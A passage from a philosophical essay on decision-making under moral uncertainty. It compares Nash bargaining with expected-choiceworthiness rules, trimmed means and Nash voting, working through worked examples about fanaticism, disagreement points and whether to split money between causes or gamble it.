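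So Jenny has a good reason to keep a plan she made with less information, but under Lloyd's rule she would give it up. The bargain can also allow for what she later learns about morality, because the original policy can specify how much influence each hypothesis will have after each possible piece of evidence. The dead hand is a problem mainly when something happens that the policy did not cover.

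In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider one such case, in which an agent commits to a policy and later becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. They propose that the agent should revise its prior to include the new possibility, then judge its commitment by the revised prior. *Geometric UDT* is partly an attempt to make this idea explicit. For an agent uncertain about values, the new possibility may be a moral view that had no part in the original bargain. Keeping to the old policy would then give that view no weight merely because the agent thought of it late.

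## When one hypothesis dominates the available options

An agent who keeps to an old policy can give a credible moral view too little weight. Nash bargaining can also give an unlikely view too much weight, so that the agent does what a hypothesis with 1% credence favours even though a hypothesis with 99% credence opposes it. In other lopsided cases, the rule gives no answer, or one that ignores how much seems to be at stake. These failures have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

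### A fallback that favours an unlikely hypothesis

Heiyau can give her savings to a clinic or to a project that relieves insect suffering. Suppose she has 99% credence that only people matter and 1% that only insects do. On the people hypothesis, the clinic is worth 1 and the insect project 0, and these values are reversed on the insect hypothesis. With the disagreement point d at (0, 0), she should fund the clinic with probability 99%.

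She could also poison the town's water supply, which is worth −200 on the people hypothesis and 0 on the insect hypothesis. If she uses the anti-utopia point of all her options as d, then d moves to (−200, 0), and she should give everything to the insects.

The check that follows from the implied weights explains this. Let G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub> be the gains over d that the insect project brings on the people and insect hypotheses. Let L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> be the differences between the clinic and the project on each. The project is the solution if

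p<sub>1</sub> × (G<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>1</sub>)/G<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> × (G<sub>2</sub> − L<sub>2</sub>)/G<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1

Since the credences sum to 1, this simplifies to

p<sub>1</sub> × L<sub>1</sub>/G<sub>1</sub> ≤ p<sub>2</sub> × L<sub>2</sub>/G<sub>2</sub>

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the same condition in a rearranged form. For each hypothesis, they multiply its credence by the fraction of its gain that depends on the choice, then compare the results. For Heiyau, that fraction is 1/200 on the people hypothesis and 1 on the insect hypothesis, so she compares 0.99 × 1/200 = 0.00495 with 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The insects would get everything at any credence in the insect hypothesis above about 0.5%. The table shows how the result changes as the fallback gets worse for people, with her credences unchanged.

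| People component of d | Probability of funding the clinic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| −10 | 89% |
| −50 | 49% |
| −99 or lower | 0% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the more likely theory has a very weak bargaining position in such cases, but that this explanation won't reassure anyone who finds the verdict fanatical.

If the anti-utopia point is calculated from only the Pareto frontier, the poisoning drops out, as Abdullah's rat research did. But suppose the poisoning would also empty a wetland of people, making it worth 1.001 on the insect hypothesis. It then joins the frontier, d returns to (−200, 0), and the insects get everything again. The random dictator point is less sensitive to the poisoning. The poisoning is now the insect hypothesis's favourite option, but the lottery has only a 1% chance of picking it, so Heiyau should fund the insect project with a probability of about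 3%. The insects would get everything only if the poisoning were worth about −9,900 or less on the people hypothesis.

If the fallback is on the Pareto frontier, the solution stays there whatever the agent's credences. The fallback can therefore also favour an unlikely hypothesis, as in the trolley case.

Heiyau can detect the effect of the poisoning by putting the clinic and the project on a scale from 0 to 1 for each hypothesis and calculating the implied weights. These are about 0.005 for the people hypothesis and 0.01 for the insect hypothesis, so the insect hypothesis has twice the weight of the other despite having only 1% credence. She should then recalculate d without the poisoning, which she was never going to choose.

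The same condition sometimes gives a result she might want to keep. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is almost certain of consequentialism but balks at killing one person for a slightly greater good, because she has a lingering credence in a rule against killing. They think her reluctance is arguably appropriate. The bargaining solution can also reject the killing, because refusing gives up only a small fraction of the possible gain on consequentialism and may secure most of the possible gain on the other theory. It matters whether the large gain on the likelier theory comes from things she might really do or from an atrocity included among the options.

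### Hypotheses that cannot gain

In a case Kaczmarek and colleagues call Nets or Wheels, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when the Against Malaria Foundation asks him for a donation that would save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense theory on which he may either give the money or keep it, but he has some credence, say 20%, in Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which keeping it is seriously wrong. Since giving is permissible on both theories and keeping the money might be seriously wrong, MEC seems to require him to give it all, however little credence he has in Singer's view.

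In Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace theory, the disagreement point is a 20% donation. A larger donation would be a gain on Singer's theory, but the common-sense theory assigns every donation the same value, so its gain is always zero. The product of the two gains is therefore zero whether George gives 20%, 60% or everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues welcome this tie. They stipulate that George may give all his money, or give 20% and spend the rest on the car. Morality would then demand a lot only from people who find demanding theories likely.

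However, this stipulation conflicts with the Pareto axiom as Kaczmarek and colleagues state it. Giving everything is better on Singer's theory and no worse on the common-sense theory, so the axiom rules out any smaller donation. If George repairs the bargain by dropping the hypothesis that cannot gain, only Singer's theory remains and he must give everything, whether his credence in it is 20% or 0.2%. This is the demandingness they hoped to avoid.

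The repaired verdict is also unstable. If the common-sense theory favoured keeping the money, however slightly, the two theories would be opposed and the recommended donation would fall from 100% to 20%. The problem seems to come from treating permission as indifference, since a theory that lets George choose need not imply that a car is as good as a child's life. MacAskill and colleagues suggest counting George's own interests as reasons for keeping the money. Leora Sung objects that this would sometimes forbid sacrifices that people are surely free to make.

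Two exactly opposed hypotheses can make the Nash product zero even for an option that the dominant hypothesis strongly favors. Suppose a machine has 98% credence that people value health, 1% that they value having as many puppies as possible, and 1% that they value having as few as possible. It can either cure a disease, which is worth 10 under the health hypothesis and changes nothing under the other two, or do nothing. If doing nothing is the disagreement point, the product is zero for both options, so the rule does not rank the cure above doing nothing.

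Dropping the two puppy hypotheses solves this case, because neither can gain. Economists who study fair division use a similar rule. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) first maximises the number of parties who receive something of value, and then the product of those parties' utilities. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) adapts the rule to problems where only some allocations are allowed. If one hypothesis gains at one surviving point and a second gains at another, both gain from a lottery between the two points. The largest group therefore contains every hypothesis that can gain at all, and the rule drops only those that cannot. Splitting a hypothesis in two raises the number of parties but doesn't change which hypotheses are dropped.

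This repair fails if the cure affects the two opposed hypotheses even slightly. Suppose the cure results in one fewer puppy, so that it is worth −0.001 under the pro-puppy hypothesis and 0.001 under the opposite one. The discarding step removes the cure because it leaves the pro-puppy hypothesis below d. The machine must then do nothing, despite its 98% credence that people value health.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski suggests bargaining within a "winning coalition", a group of hypotheses that very probably includes the right one. The machine could leave out the hypothesis that favours puppies, keep those that hold the other 99% of its credence, and cure the disease. But the excluded hypothesis would then have no protection, so the machine would kill every puppy if that made the cure slightly faster.

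The choice of coalition may also depend on how the machine lists its hypotheses. Suppose it drops the least likely ones until it has removed 5% of its credence. A hypothesis with 6% credence stays in, but if the machine lists that hypothesis as six copies at 1% each, it may drop five of them.

Changing the disagreement point seems safer. With either the anti-utopia point or the random dictator point, the machine should carry out the cure with probability 99%, so the hypothesis that favours puppies, which has 1% credence, keeps a 1% chance of stopping the cure but can no longer veto it. But the anti-utopia point brings back Heiyau's problem with terrible options.

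A veto is harder to notice than a product of zero for every option, because the program still returns a definite answer, the fallback. Demski expects the extreme version, in which every hypothesis has an exact opposite, to be common when machine learning supplies the hypotheses. An agent whose answer is her own fallback should therefore check whether one unlikely hypothesis is blocking every change.

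### Lopsided stakes

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes an agent with equal credence in Singer's demanding view of charity and in Dudeism, a jocular religion inspired by *The Big Lebowski*. Dudeism's main teaching is that life is complicated and people should take it easy. Baker thinks the agent should devote far more of her resources to helping others than to bowling and drinking white Russians. He objects that versions of MEC that normalise the theories give Dudeism as much weight as Singer's view, and a Nash bargain does the same.

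Suppose that on Singer's view famine relief is worth 1,000 and bowling 0, while on Dudeism famine relief is worth 0 and bowling 1. If the disagreement point d is (0, 0), the Nash solution implies that the agent should toss a coin between them. If she can divide her money and both theories value it linearly, she may instead spend half on each. Changing the 1,000 to a billion makes no difference. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects to these coin tosses on much the same grounds as Peitler and Schlag, and the objection is especially strong when one option might save many lives and the other would provide a pleasant evening.

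When the bargaining solution is a lottery whose odds match the agent's credences, she should ask whether her model includes enough choices to capture what is at stake. Suppose she must also decide whether to accept a stressful promotion. Accepting is worth 100 on Singer's view, because she could donate more, and declining is worth 9 on Dudeism. She should now give her money to famine relief and decline the promotion, a plan worth 1,000 on Singer's view and 9 on Dudeism. This is the bargaining solution at any credence in Singer's view from 10% to about 91%.

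But this works only because the promotion matters more than bowling according to Dudeism. If only bowling mattered according to Dudeism, adding other choices could strengthen its claim to the money.

The agent could instead increase the exponent on Singer's view to reflect its higher stakes. This requires an intertheoretic comparison, which she may have chosen bargaining to avoid. It can also bring back fanaticism. If the stakes are 1,000 to 1 and she multiplies each credence by them, famine relief gets 99.9% of the money. A hypothesis with one-in-a-million credence could determine how nearly all of the money is spent if the stakes were large enough according to that hypothesis.

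Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism must be timid, meaning that it does not always let an enormous increase in a possible payoff make up for a tiny reduction in its probability. The Nash bargain is timid about moral stakes in much the same way, since a millionfold increase in what famine relief is worth on Singer's view would not change how the money is divided. This seems a serious drawback when the credences are equal, but more reasonable when the high-stakes view has a credence of one in a million.

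### Broad and narrow hypotheses

Ravi owns ten fields and must decide whether to plough each one. On a broad hypothesis, only food matters, and each ploughed field is worth 1. On a narrow hypothesis, only a rare orchid that grows in one of the fields matters, and leaving that field alone is worth 1. Ploughing the other nine fields makes no difference on the narrow hypothesis, so Ravi ploughs them.

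Let q be his credence in the narrow hypothesis and x the probability that he spares the orchid. With d at the anti-utopia point over all options, which is (0, 0), the gains are 10 − x on the broad hypothesis and x on the narrow one. The sum of logarithms is largest when

(1 − q)/(10 − x) = q/x

This gives x = 10q, up to a maximum of 1. At a credence of 4%, Ravi should spare the orchid with probability 40%, and at 10% or more he should spare it for certain.

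Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) offer a standard for judging this result in *Fair Public Decision Making*, which studies groups that must settle several issues at once. They start from proportionality, which requires that each of n people get at least 1/n of the value she would get if she decided every issue herself. No rule can guarantee this when each issue must go one way or the other, but they show that maximising the Nash product satisfies or approximates three weaker versions. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) develops its own standard from the same starting point.

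If shares are set by credence instead of being equal, proportionality at q = 4% requires an average of 9.6 ploughed fields for the broad hypothesis and a 4% chance of sparing the orchid for the narrow one. The Nash solution gives the broad hypothesis an average of 9.6 fields and the narrow one a 40% chance. The broad hypothesis therefore gets exactly its share, and the narrow one gets all the benefit of the two not conflicting over the other nine fields.

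That seems fair if Ravi thinks each hypothesis, if true, has about the same total amount at stake. Losing the orchid would then be a complete failure on the narrow hypothesis, while sparing it would sacrifice only a tenth of what matters on the broad one. MEC gives a similar result if Ravi scales both hypotheses from 0 to 1, because sparing the orchid then has the higher expected choiceworthiness once his credence in the narrow hypothesis passes 1/11, or about 9%.

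The bargain's result is harder to defend if Ravi thinks the orchid is worth about as much on the narrow hypothesis as one field of food is on the broad one. Under MEC, he would then plough all ten fields unless his credence in the narrow hypothesis exceeded 50%. The bargain gives the orchid a much better chance merely because nothing else has value on the narrow hypothesis.

Ravi can test for this by adding fields where no orchids grow. With a hundred fields, a credence of 1% is enough to save the orchid for certain, though nothing about the orchid has changed. Two repairs work, but only if the narrow hypothesis is exactly indifferent about the other fields. Ravi can leave those fields out, or he can use the frontier for the anti-utopia point, which has the same effect because it raises the broad hypothesis's fallback from 0 to 9 fields. The table gives the probability of sparing the orchid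 at a credence of 4%, first if the narrow hypothesis is indifferent about the other nine fields and then if it very slightly favours leaving them unploughed.

| Disagreement point | Indifferent about the other fields | Slightly against ploughing them |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, all options | 40% | 40% |
| Anti-utopia, Pareto frontier | 4% | 40% |
| Random dictator | 4% | 5.4% |

The first entry for the random dictator point assumes that Ravi excludes dominated options when breaking ties. In the second column, even the slightest preference puts the option of leaving all ten fields unploughed on the frontier, so the frontier's anti-utopia point drops back to 0 for the broad hypothesis. The random dictator point changes much less because that option has only a 4% chance in its lottery.

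### What a small minority keeps

An agent who is almost certain of one hypothesis still has to give the others something. With the anti-utopia point over all options, we can calculate the minimum. Let m<sub>i</sub> be the largest gain available on hypothesis i and g<sub>i</sub> its gain at the solution. Applying the check to the option that is best on this hypothesis gives p<sub>i</sub> × m<sub>i</sub>/g<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1, because no option has a negative gain on any other hypothesis. Therefore

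g<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>i</sub> × m<sub>i</sub>

A hypothesis with a weight of 1% thus keeps at least 1% of its largest gain, and one with a weight of 99% keeps at least 99%. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) gives the equal-weight version for divisible goods, in which each of N parties gets at least 1/N of the value it would get from receiving everything.

MEC guarantees no such minimum. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that favours the left-hand room, where it would save two people on average, and 1% credence in a deontological theory that requires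 it to help the person it can see.

| Room | Utilitarian (99%) | Deontological (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

MEC sends the robot right, as the 1% theory requires. Szabo and colleagues consider this unacceptable because the robot ignores a theory that almost everyone affected by its decisions supports. If the deontological difference between the rooms were less than 99 instead of 9,000, MEC would send the robot left and give the deontological theory nothing. In a Nash bargain with d at the anti-utopia point, the robot should go left with probability 99%, however large or small that difference is.

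The less likely theory's share need not be a 1% chance of going right, which would be a strange thing to build into a firefighting robot. Suppose a third option had 99% of the largest gain on the utilitarian theory and nearly all of it on the deontological one, perhaps because the robot could drag the collapsed person into the hallway on its way to the left door. The bargain would select this option for certain. In effect, the robot gives up at most 1% of the largest gain on the likelier theory and looks for the best use of that sacrifice.

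These concessions can add up. Suppose an agent has 90% credence in one hypothesis and 0.1% in each of a hundred others, and each hypothesis assigns value only to spending on its own cause. If she can divide her money, under Nash bargaining she should spend a tenth of it on the hundred unlikely causes. Under MEC, she would give them nothing if the stakes were comparable. An agent who thinks of more possibilities therefore spends more on unlikely causes, as long as thinking of them lowers her credence in the main hypothesis.

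The guaranteed minimum also gives less protection than it seems to. When Heiyau gives everything to the insects, the people hypothesis gains 200 over d, out of a possible 201. Most of this gain comes from not poisoning the town, so the hypothesis gets 99.5% of its maximum gain, more than the guarantee requires, even though she does nothing it recommends.

### How far the rule resists fanaticism

Kaczmarek and colleagues claim that the bargaining approach has principled grounds for avoiding fanaticism. In their case Lives or Souls, a donor is almost certain that she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, where her money will save a child's life. She also has a tiny credence in a religion according to which the Against Hell Foundation saves souls from eternal damnation and a soul is worth astronomically more than a life. If that credence is 0.01% and she has $10,000 to give, under their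 theory she gives one dollar to the Against Hell Foundation. Their proof relies on the fact that changing a theory's unit of value doesn't change the solution.

The proof also deals with a problem that Baker raises for MEC. For any moral theory, there could be another version with the same verdicts and reasons on which everything matters a thousand times more. Baker argues that we can't know that all such versions are false, and under MEC even a tiny credence in a sufficiently extreme one can determine the choice. In a Nash bargain, the two versions differ only in their unit of utility, so they count as copies of one hypothesis and the agent adds up her credences in them. The bargain doesn't solve the problem of infinite stakes, because a theory on which some acts are infinitely bad generally has no vNM utility function and the agent has to leave it out.

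This proof covers only the size of a hypothesis's stakes, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism that comes from the fallback or from narrowness. Lives or Souls can become such a case if the donor includes the rest of her life in the bargain. Suppose the donation is one of 10,000 equally important choices on her ordinary moral view, but the only one that matters on the religious view. With d at the anti-utopia point over all options, Ravi's formula gives 10,000 × 0.01% = 100%, so she should give all the money to the Against Hell Foundation. Her ordinary view still determines the other 9,999 choices, which makes this much less extreme than Heiyau's original decision to devote nearly all her time, money and energy to insects, but Kaczmarek and colleagues expected bargaining to prevent this donation.

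Baker says that fanaticism is not a problem for MEC's rivals, including a moral parliament whose delegates bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more cautious about their own model. They conclude that it is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC but not completely immune. They also conclude that it is unclear whether their condition for an unlikely theory to take control holds in the real cases that worry people.

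Their verdict seems right for the approach as a whole, but the risk varies a lot with the disagreement point. The random dictator point gives the unlikely hypothesis 3% in Heiyau's case with the wetland and about 5% in Ravi's, while the frontier version of anti-utopia gives it 100% and 40% respectively. In Lives or Souls, the random dictator point would give the Against Hell Foundation a 0.01% chance of the donation, if the donor excludes dominated options when breaking ties. An agent who turns to bargaining mainly to escape fanaticism therefore has a good reason to use the random dictator point, but she should first check whether any unlikely hypothesis favours an option that would be catastrophic according to the others.

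## Judging the result against rival rules

An agent who has no way to compare utilities across her hypotheses can still use MEC if a formula puts them on a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash solution mainly with this kind of MEC, because it needs no more information.

### MEC with normalised units

To normalise, the agent chooses a measure of how spread out a theory's utilities are across the options. She rescales each theory's utilities so that this measure is the same for every theory, then picks the option with the highest credence-weighted sum. The simplest measure is the range, which is the difference in utility between the best option and the worst. Another is the variance, which is the average squared difference between each option's utility and the mean.

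The two measures can give quite different weights. Suppose there are a hundred options. One theory gives a single option the value 1 and the rest 0, while another gives half of them 1 and half 0. Equalising the ranges makes the step from 0 to 1 count equally on both theories. Equalising the variances makes it count about five times as much on the first, because that theory gives nearly every option the same value. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the variance as the measure that most plausibly gives every theory "equal say". This has some appeal, since the first theory values only one option above the rest. But if the agent listed that option in fifty trivially different versions, most of the theory's extra weight would disappear. Such duplicates affect neither the range nor a Nash bargain from the anti-utopia point.

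The choice of method hardly matters in many ordinary cases. Noor, who has inherited the church, gives each option a welfare value and an excellence value: (10, 0) for the shelter, (7, 6) for the music school, (2, 10) for the concert hall and (0, 4) for an empty building. The table gives the credences in welfare at which each method selects the school for certain. The bargain uses the anti-utopia point of the listed options as its disagreement point.

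| Options that set the scale | Nash bargain | MEC, equal ranges | MEC, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three proposals | 40–62.5% | 39–62% | 39–62% |
| All four options | 48–70% | 44–67% | 47–69% |

The similarity is unsurprising, because the Nash solution always maximises some weighted sum of utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, classes the Nash solution as a "collective" normalisation, in which each theory's unit depends on the utilities of all the theories. The range and variance normalisations are individual, since the agent can calculate each theory's unit from that theory's utilities alone.

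The methods differ more outside those bands. Noor has 70% credence in welfare. If the three proposals set the scale, she should build the shelter under both versions of MEC. The bargain gives the school an 80% chance and the shelter 20%. Under MEC she would switch from one building to the other at about 62% credence, whereas the bargain shifts the odds gradually but requires a lottery.

### Aversion to moral risk

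The rules differ more sharply over two acts in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft, a with expected utilities of (1.5, 1.5) and b with (2, 1). With equal credences and d at (0, 0), the bargain selects a, because its product is 1.5 and b's is √2. (The 2019 draft prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.) MEC ranks the acts equally, and normalising over the two acts does not break the tie, because b is better by 0.5 on one theory and worse by 0.5 on the other.

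Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this moral risk aversion. The agent gives up some expected choiceworthiness to avoid doing badly on either theory. Here she would accept anything above 1.41 on both theories in place of b, a sacrifice of up to 6% of b's average. The sacrifice grows quickly as an option becomes more lopsided. An option worth (2.9, 0.1) also averages 1.5, but she would give it up for one worth only 0.54 on both.

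The strength of the aversion also depends on the disagreement point d. With d at (−10, −10), she would give up b only for something worth more than about 1.49 on both theories, so she is nearly neutral. With d at the anti-utopia point of the two acts, (1.5, 1), she would toss a coin between them. An agent who thinks a certain degree of moral caution is right cannot choose that degree directly, because her disagreement point determines it.

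### Splitting the money or tossing a coin for it

This kind of caution might seem to explain why people divide their donations. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, James can give money to poverty relief or animal welfare. He knows what each charity would achieve, but not how much animal suffering matters compared with human poverty. Many people in his position want to give something to both. If each theory's utility rises linearly with the money given to its cause, MEC almost never recommends a split, but the bargain with d at the anti-utopia point recommends dividing the money in proportion to James's credences.

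The Nash solution, however, recommends a gamble just as strongly as a split. If James gives a fraction λ of his budget to poverty relief, the result is worth λ on one theory and 1 − λ on the other. If he instead holds a lottery for the whole budget, which poverty relief wins with probability λ, the expected utilities are the same: λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 0 = λ on the first theory and 1 − λ on the second. The Nash product depends only on these expected utilities, so a 60–40 split and a 60–40 lottery tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin.

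The rule can even favour a gamble that is risky on every theory. A coin toss worth (3, 3) on heads and (0, 0) on tails has expected utilities of (1.5, 1.5), so the rule ranks it level with a sure (1.5, 1.5) and above a sure (2, 1). Because the rule is averse to moral risk, the agent would turn down a certain gain on both theories for a gamble with an even chance of no gain on either.

Greaves adds in her talk that the wish to hedge is just as strong when the doubt is about facts. Someone who is sure that only lives matter, but unsure which of two medicines works, may also want to fund both. Under the bargain, which is neutral about factual risk, she would put everything on the more promising medicine. If her wish to hedge is a mistake, James's may be the same mistake, but if it is sound, the bargain is flawed because it allows hedging only when the doubt is about values.

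One possible reply is based on what would happen if everyone followed the rule. If a thousand donors with equal budgets and 60% credence in the same theory each tossed a weighted coin, the cause that theory favours would usually receive between 57% and 63% of the total, so society would get a split whichever method the donors used. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this brings a coordination problem into a question about one agent's moral uncertainty, and that it is better to handle the two separately. James may also be the only donor in a position to help.

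Another reply is that utility is rarely linear in the amount given to a cause. If each theory's utility is the square root of the fraction its cause receives, an even split has utility 0.71 on both theories, while a fair coin toss for the whole sum has an expected utility of only 0.5. Nash bargaining then ranks the split strictly above the coin toss, but so does MEC at equal credence, so bargaining loses its supposed advantage. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that the convincing cases for splitting are of this kind, and that in other cases splitting may be no better than giving everything to one cause.

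One could also change the rule to take logarithms of the gains in each outcome before averaging over the facts. A gamble that might leave a theory with no gain would then score minus infinity, and James would split. But this overrides the attitude to risk built into each theory. Suppose a coin toss is worth 3.5 on both theories if it lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails, while a safe option is worth 1.9 on both. The toss averages 2, so both theories rank it higher. The changed rule values the toss at only √(3.5 × 0.5), or 1.32, and so picks the safe option, which both theories rank lower.

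Finally, James could break ties by choosing the option that involves less chance, but this works only when the tie is exact. If dividing the money costs 1% in fees, a 60–40 split is worth (0.594, 0.396) and the gamble is worth (0.6, 0.4), so the bargaining solution is the gamble. The representatives in Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace would also choose the gamble if their contracts could include lotteries, since both would gain.

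None of these replies shows that bargaining explains why people split money between causes. But MEC doesn't explain it either, and when two causes tie, MEC is also indifferent between dividing the money and gambling with it. The objection therefore seems to remove an argument for bargaining more than it gives a reason to reject bargaining.

### Independence

The lottery in James's case also conflicts with Independence, the vNM axiom behind Peitler and Schlag's argument about coin tosses. The axiom requires two equally good lotteries to stay equally good when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. Suppose A is worth (1, 0) and B is worth (0, 1), with equal credences and d at (0, 0). A and B tie because both have a product of zero. Mixing A equally with A gives A again, but mixing B equally with A gives a fair coin toss between the two, which has a product of 0.5,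 so the mixtures no longer tie.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this in itself as an objection, because any rule that really differs from MEC must violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Hänni and Popper (2023) disagree in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, relying on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the agent and every theory have vNM utility functions, and she weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever all the theories do. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights, but she must use the same ones in every choice.

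A single Nash bargain passes this test because its solution maximises some weighted sum, but a series of bargains may fail it. In Hänni and Popper's example, the options in one choice are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) under the two theories, and the options in another are worth (2, 0) and (0, 1). At equal credence, the agent tosses a coin each time. The toss is optimal in the first choice only if the theories have equal weight, but in the second choice only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first. Hänni and Popper conclude that the Nash solution is not a rational procedure for an agent who has more than one choice to make.

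The inconsistency leads to a loss here. Together, the two tosses have an expected value of (1.5, 1). If the agent took (0, 1) in the first choice and (2, 0) in the second, she would get (2, 1), which is better on the first theory and no worse on the second. A joint bargain over both choices would select this plan, so the loss is another form of the small-worlds problem.

MEC passes the test only with a fixed exchange rate, though Hänni and Popper think it passes easily. If the agent equalises the ranges separately in each choice, the weights are equal in the first and one to two in the second, as in the bargain. Both choices are then ties, and she may take (1, 0) in the first and (0, 1) in the second, for a total of (1, 1). Normalised MEC avoids this only if she sets the units once, over a broad set of options, and keeps them. She could also take the weights implied by a rough lifetime bargain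 and keep those fixed.

Dropping Independence could also let others exploit the agent. Suppose she tosses the coin between A and B and it lands on A. If she now starts a new bargain, she faces the same two opposed options and will want to toss again. She would even pay for another toss, and would want to do the same after each one. If the payment lowers utility by 0.05 on both theories, a toss is worth (0.45, 0.45), which has a product of 0.45, compared with zero for A.

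She avoids being exploited if she treats the first toss as final. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, argues that dropping the axiom does not make an agent irrational or exploitable, and cites updateless decision theory. That seems right for agents who keep to the policy they chose in advance, but a person who often reconsiders her values would be safer with MEC.

### How Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict changed

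In her talk, Greaves judged bargaining "if anything slightly inferior" to MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reach a similar verdict in their 2019 draft, citing the small-worlds problem and the form that bargaining's aversion to moral risk takes. They add that the best way to resist this conclusion is to appeal to fanaticism. In the abstract of their 2023 working paper, they still judge MEC better than bargaining.

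The 2024 article leaves the question open. It finds that the bargaining model does many of the things people had hoped a moral parliament would do, but that MEC with normalised units does them too.

The later verdict looks better supported. Normalised MEC also has the small-worlds problem, so the problem counts seriously against bargaining only if the alternative is MEC with a known exchange rate. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an agent should ever prefer a lottery to every definite option, and how much she should give up to avoid doing badly on an unlikely theory.

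### Trimmed means and medians

Szabo and colleagues keep MEC's common scale but change how the agent averages, to stop an unlikely theory with enormous stakes from deciding the choice, as one did for their firefighting robot. For each option, the agent orders the theories from the lowest score to the highest. She discards as many theories from the bottom as she can without removing more than a fraction k of her credence, and does the same at the top. She then compares the options by the credence-weighted average of their remaining scores. This "k-trimmed mean" is the same as MEC when k is zero. With k at 10%, the robot discards the deontological theory and goes to the left-hand room.

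Under their other rule, the agent picks the option with the highest weighted median, which is the score with at most half the credence above it and at most half below.

To compare the rules, they call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would then determine the ranking on their own. They prove that MEC and maximin, which judges each option by its lowest score on any theory, are both k-fanatical for every k above zero. The k-trimmed mean resists added theories with a total credence of up to k, but no more. The median rule is not fanatical at any credence below one half.

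The drawback is that the agent ignores some stakes that matter. Under the median rule, any theory with more than half the credence determines every choice, as it does under "my favourite theory". Szabo and colleagues admit that this drawback may be too serious and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

The trimmed mean has another defect, which is easier to repair. Because it discards whole theories, and may discard different ones for different options, it can select an option that is worse on every theory. Take k = 10% and these scores:

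| Theory | Credence | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 21 | 19.5 |
| Second | 30% | 0 | −0.1 |
| Third | 60% | 20 | 19.9 |

For option a, the first theory has the highest score, so the agent discards it. The rest contribute 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12, or 13.3 if she scales their credences to sum to 1. For option b, the first theory's score is in the middle, so she discards nothing. The average is 13.86, so b wins. If she removed exactly 10% of the credence from each end, discarding only part of a theory's credence where necessary, a would win by 15 to 14.85. This version would also stop her from changing the result by splitting a theory into two copies small enough to discard.

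Neither the trimmed mean nor the median can replace the bargain for an agent who has no common scale. Both compare the theories' scores directly, so they need a shared zero as well as a shared unit. Adding 100 to every score on one theory would not change the option chosen under MEC or the Nash solution, but it could move that theory from the lowest score to the highest and change both the trimmed mean and the median.

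### Nash voting is a different rule

In machine ethics, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes another method named after Nash, "Nash voting", for training simulated agents to act on several moral theories at once. Reinforcement learning normally trains a program to maximise a single reward. Here, each theory instead has a budget of votes to spend for or against the available actions as the agent proceeds. The program weights each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Training adjusts how each theory's votes are cast to best serve that theory's aims.

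The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing her own strategy alone. Unlike Nash bargaining, the method does not maximise a product of gains, and its results can be very different.

In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's tests, a trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. The scores below are for a group of ten people.

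| Option | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts of training, Nash voting never selected the obvious compromise of diverting the trolley, because whichever theory has more credence gets its favourite option. For example, if utilitarianism has 55% credence, deontology has 45%, and each has one vote weighted by its credence, utilitarianism puts its whole vote on pushing, which gives that option 0.55. Deontology has only 0.45 to divide between opposing pushing and supporting another option, so pushing stays at least 0.1 ahead.

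A Nash bargain does not have this defect. With d at the anti-utopia point, (−10, −4), the gains are (9, 0) for pushing, (8, 3) for diverting and (0, 4) for doing nothing. The agent should divert the trolley at any credence in utilitarianism from 25% to 89%. MEC with equal variances gives almost the same range, from 23% to 88%. The theories in a bargain have no budget to spend tactically, because the agent calculates the solution from their actual utilities.

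Ecoffet and Lehman also object that Nash voting can ignore the stakes. When the agent could only divert the trolley or do nothing, the theory with more credence won, however many people were on the track, because voters gain nothing by holding back votes in a single choice. A bargain over two opposed options also ignores the number, because it has no other choice to compare this one with. It would produce a lottery, though, instead of a win for the theory with more credence. Both methods can become sensitive to stakes once they cover several choices. When Ecoffet and Lehman ran two trolley problems in a row without renewing the voting budgets, the voters saved some votes for the second problem in case it mattered more.

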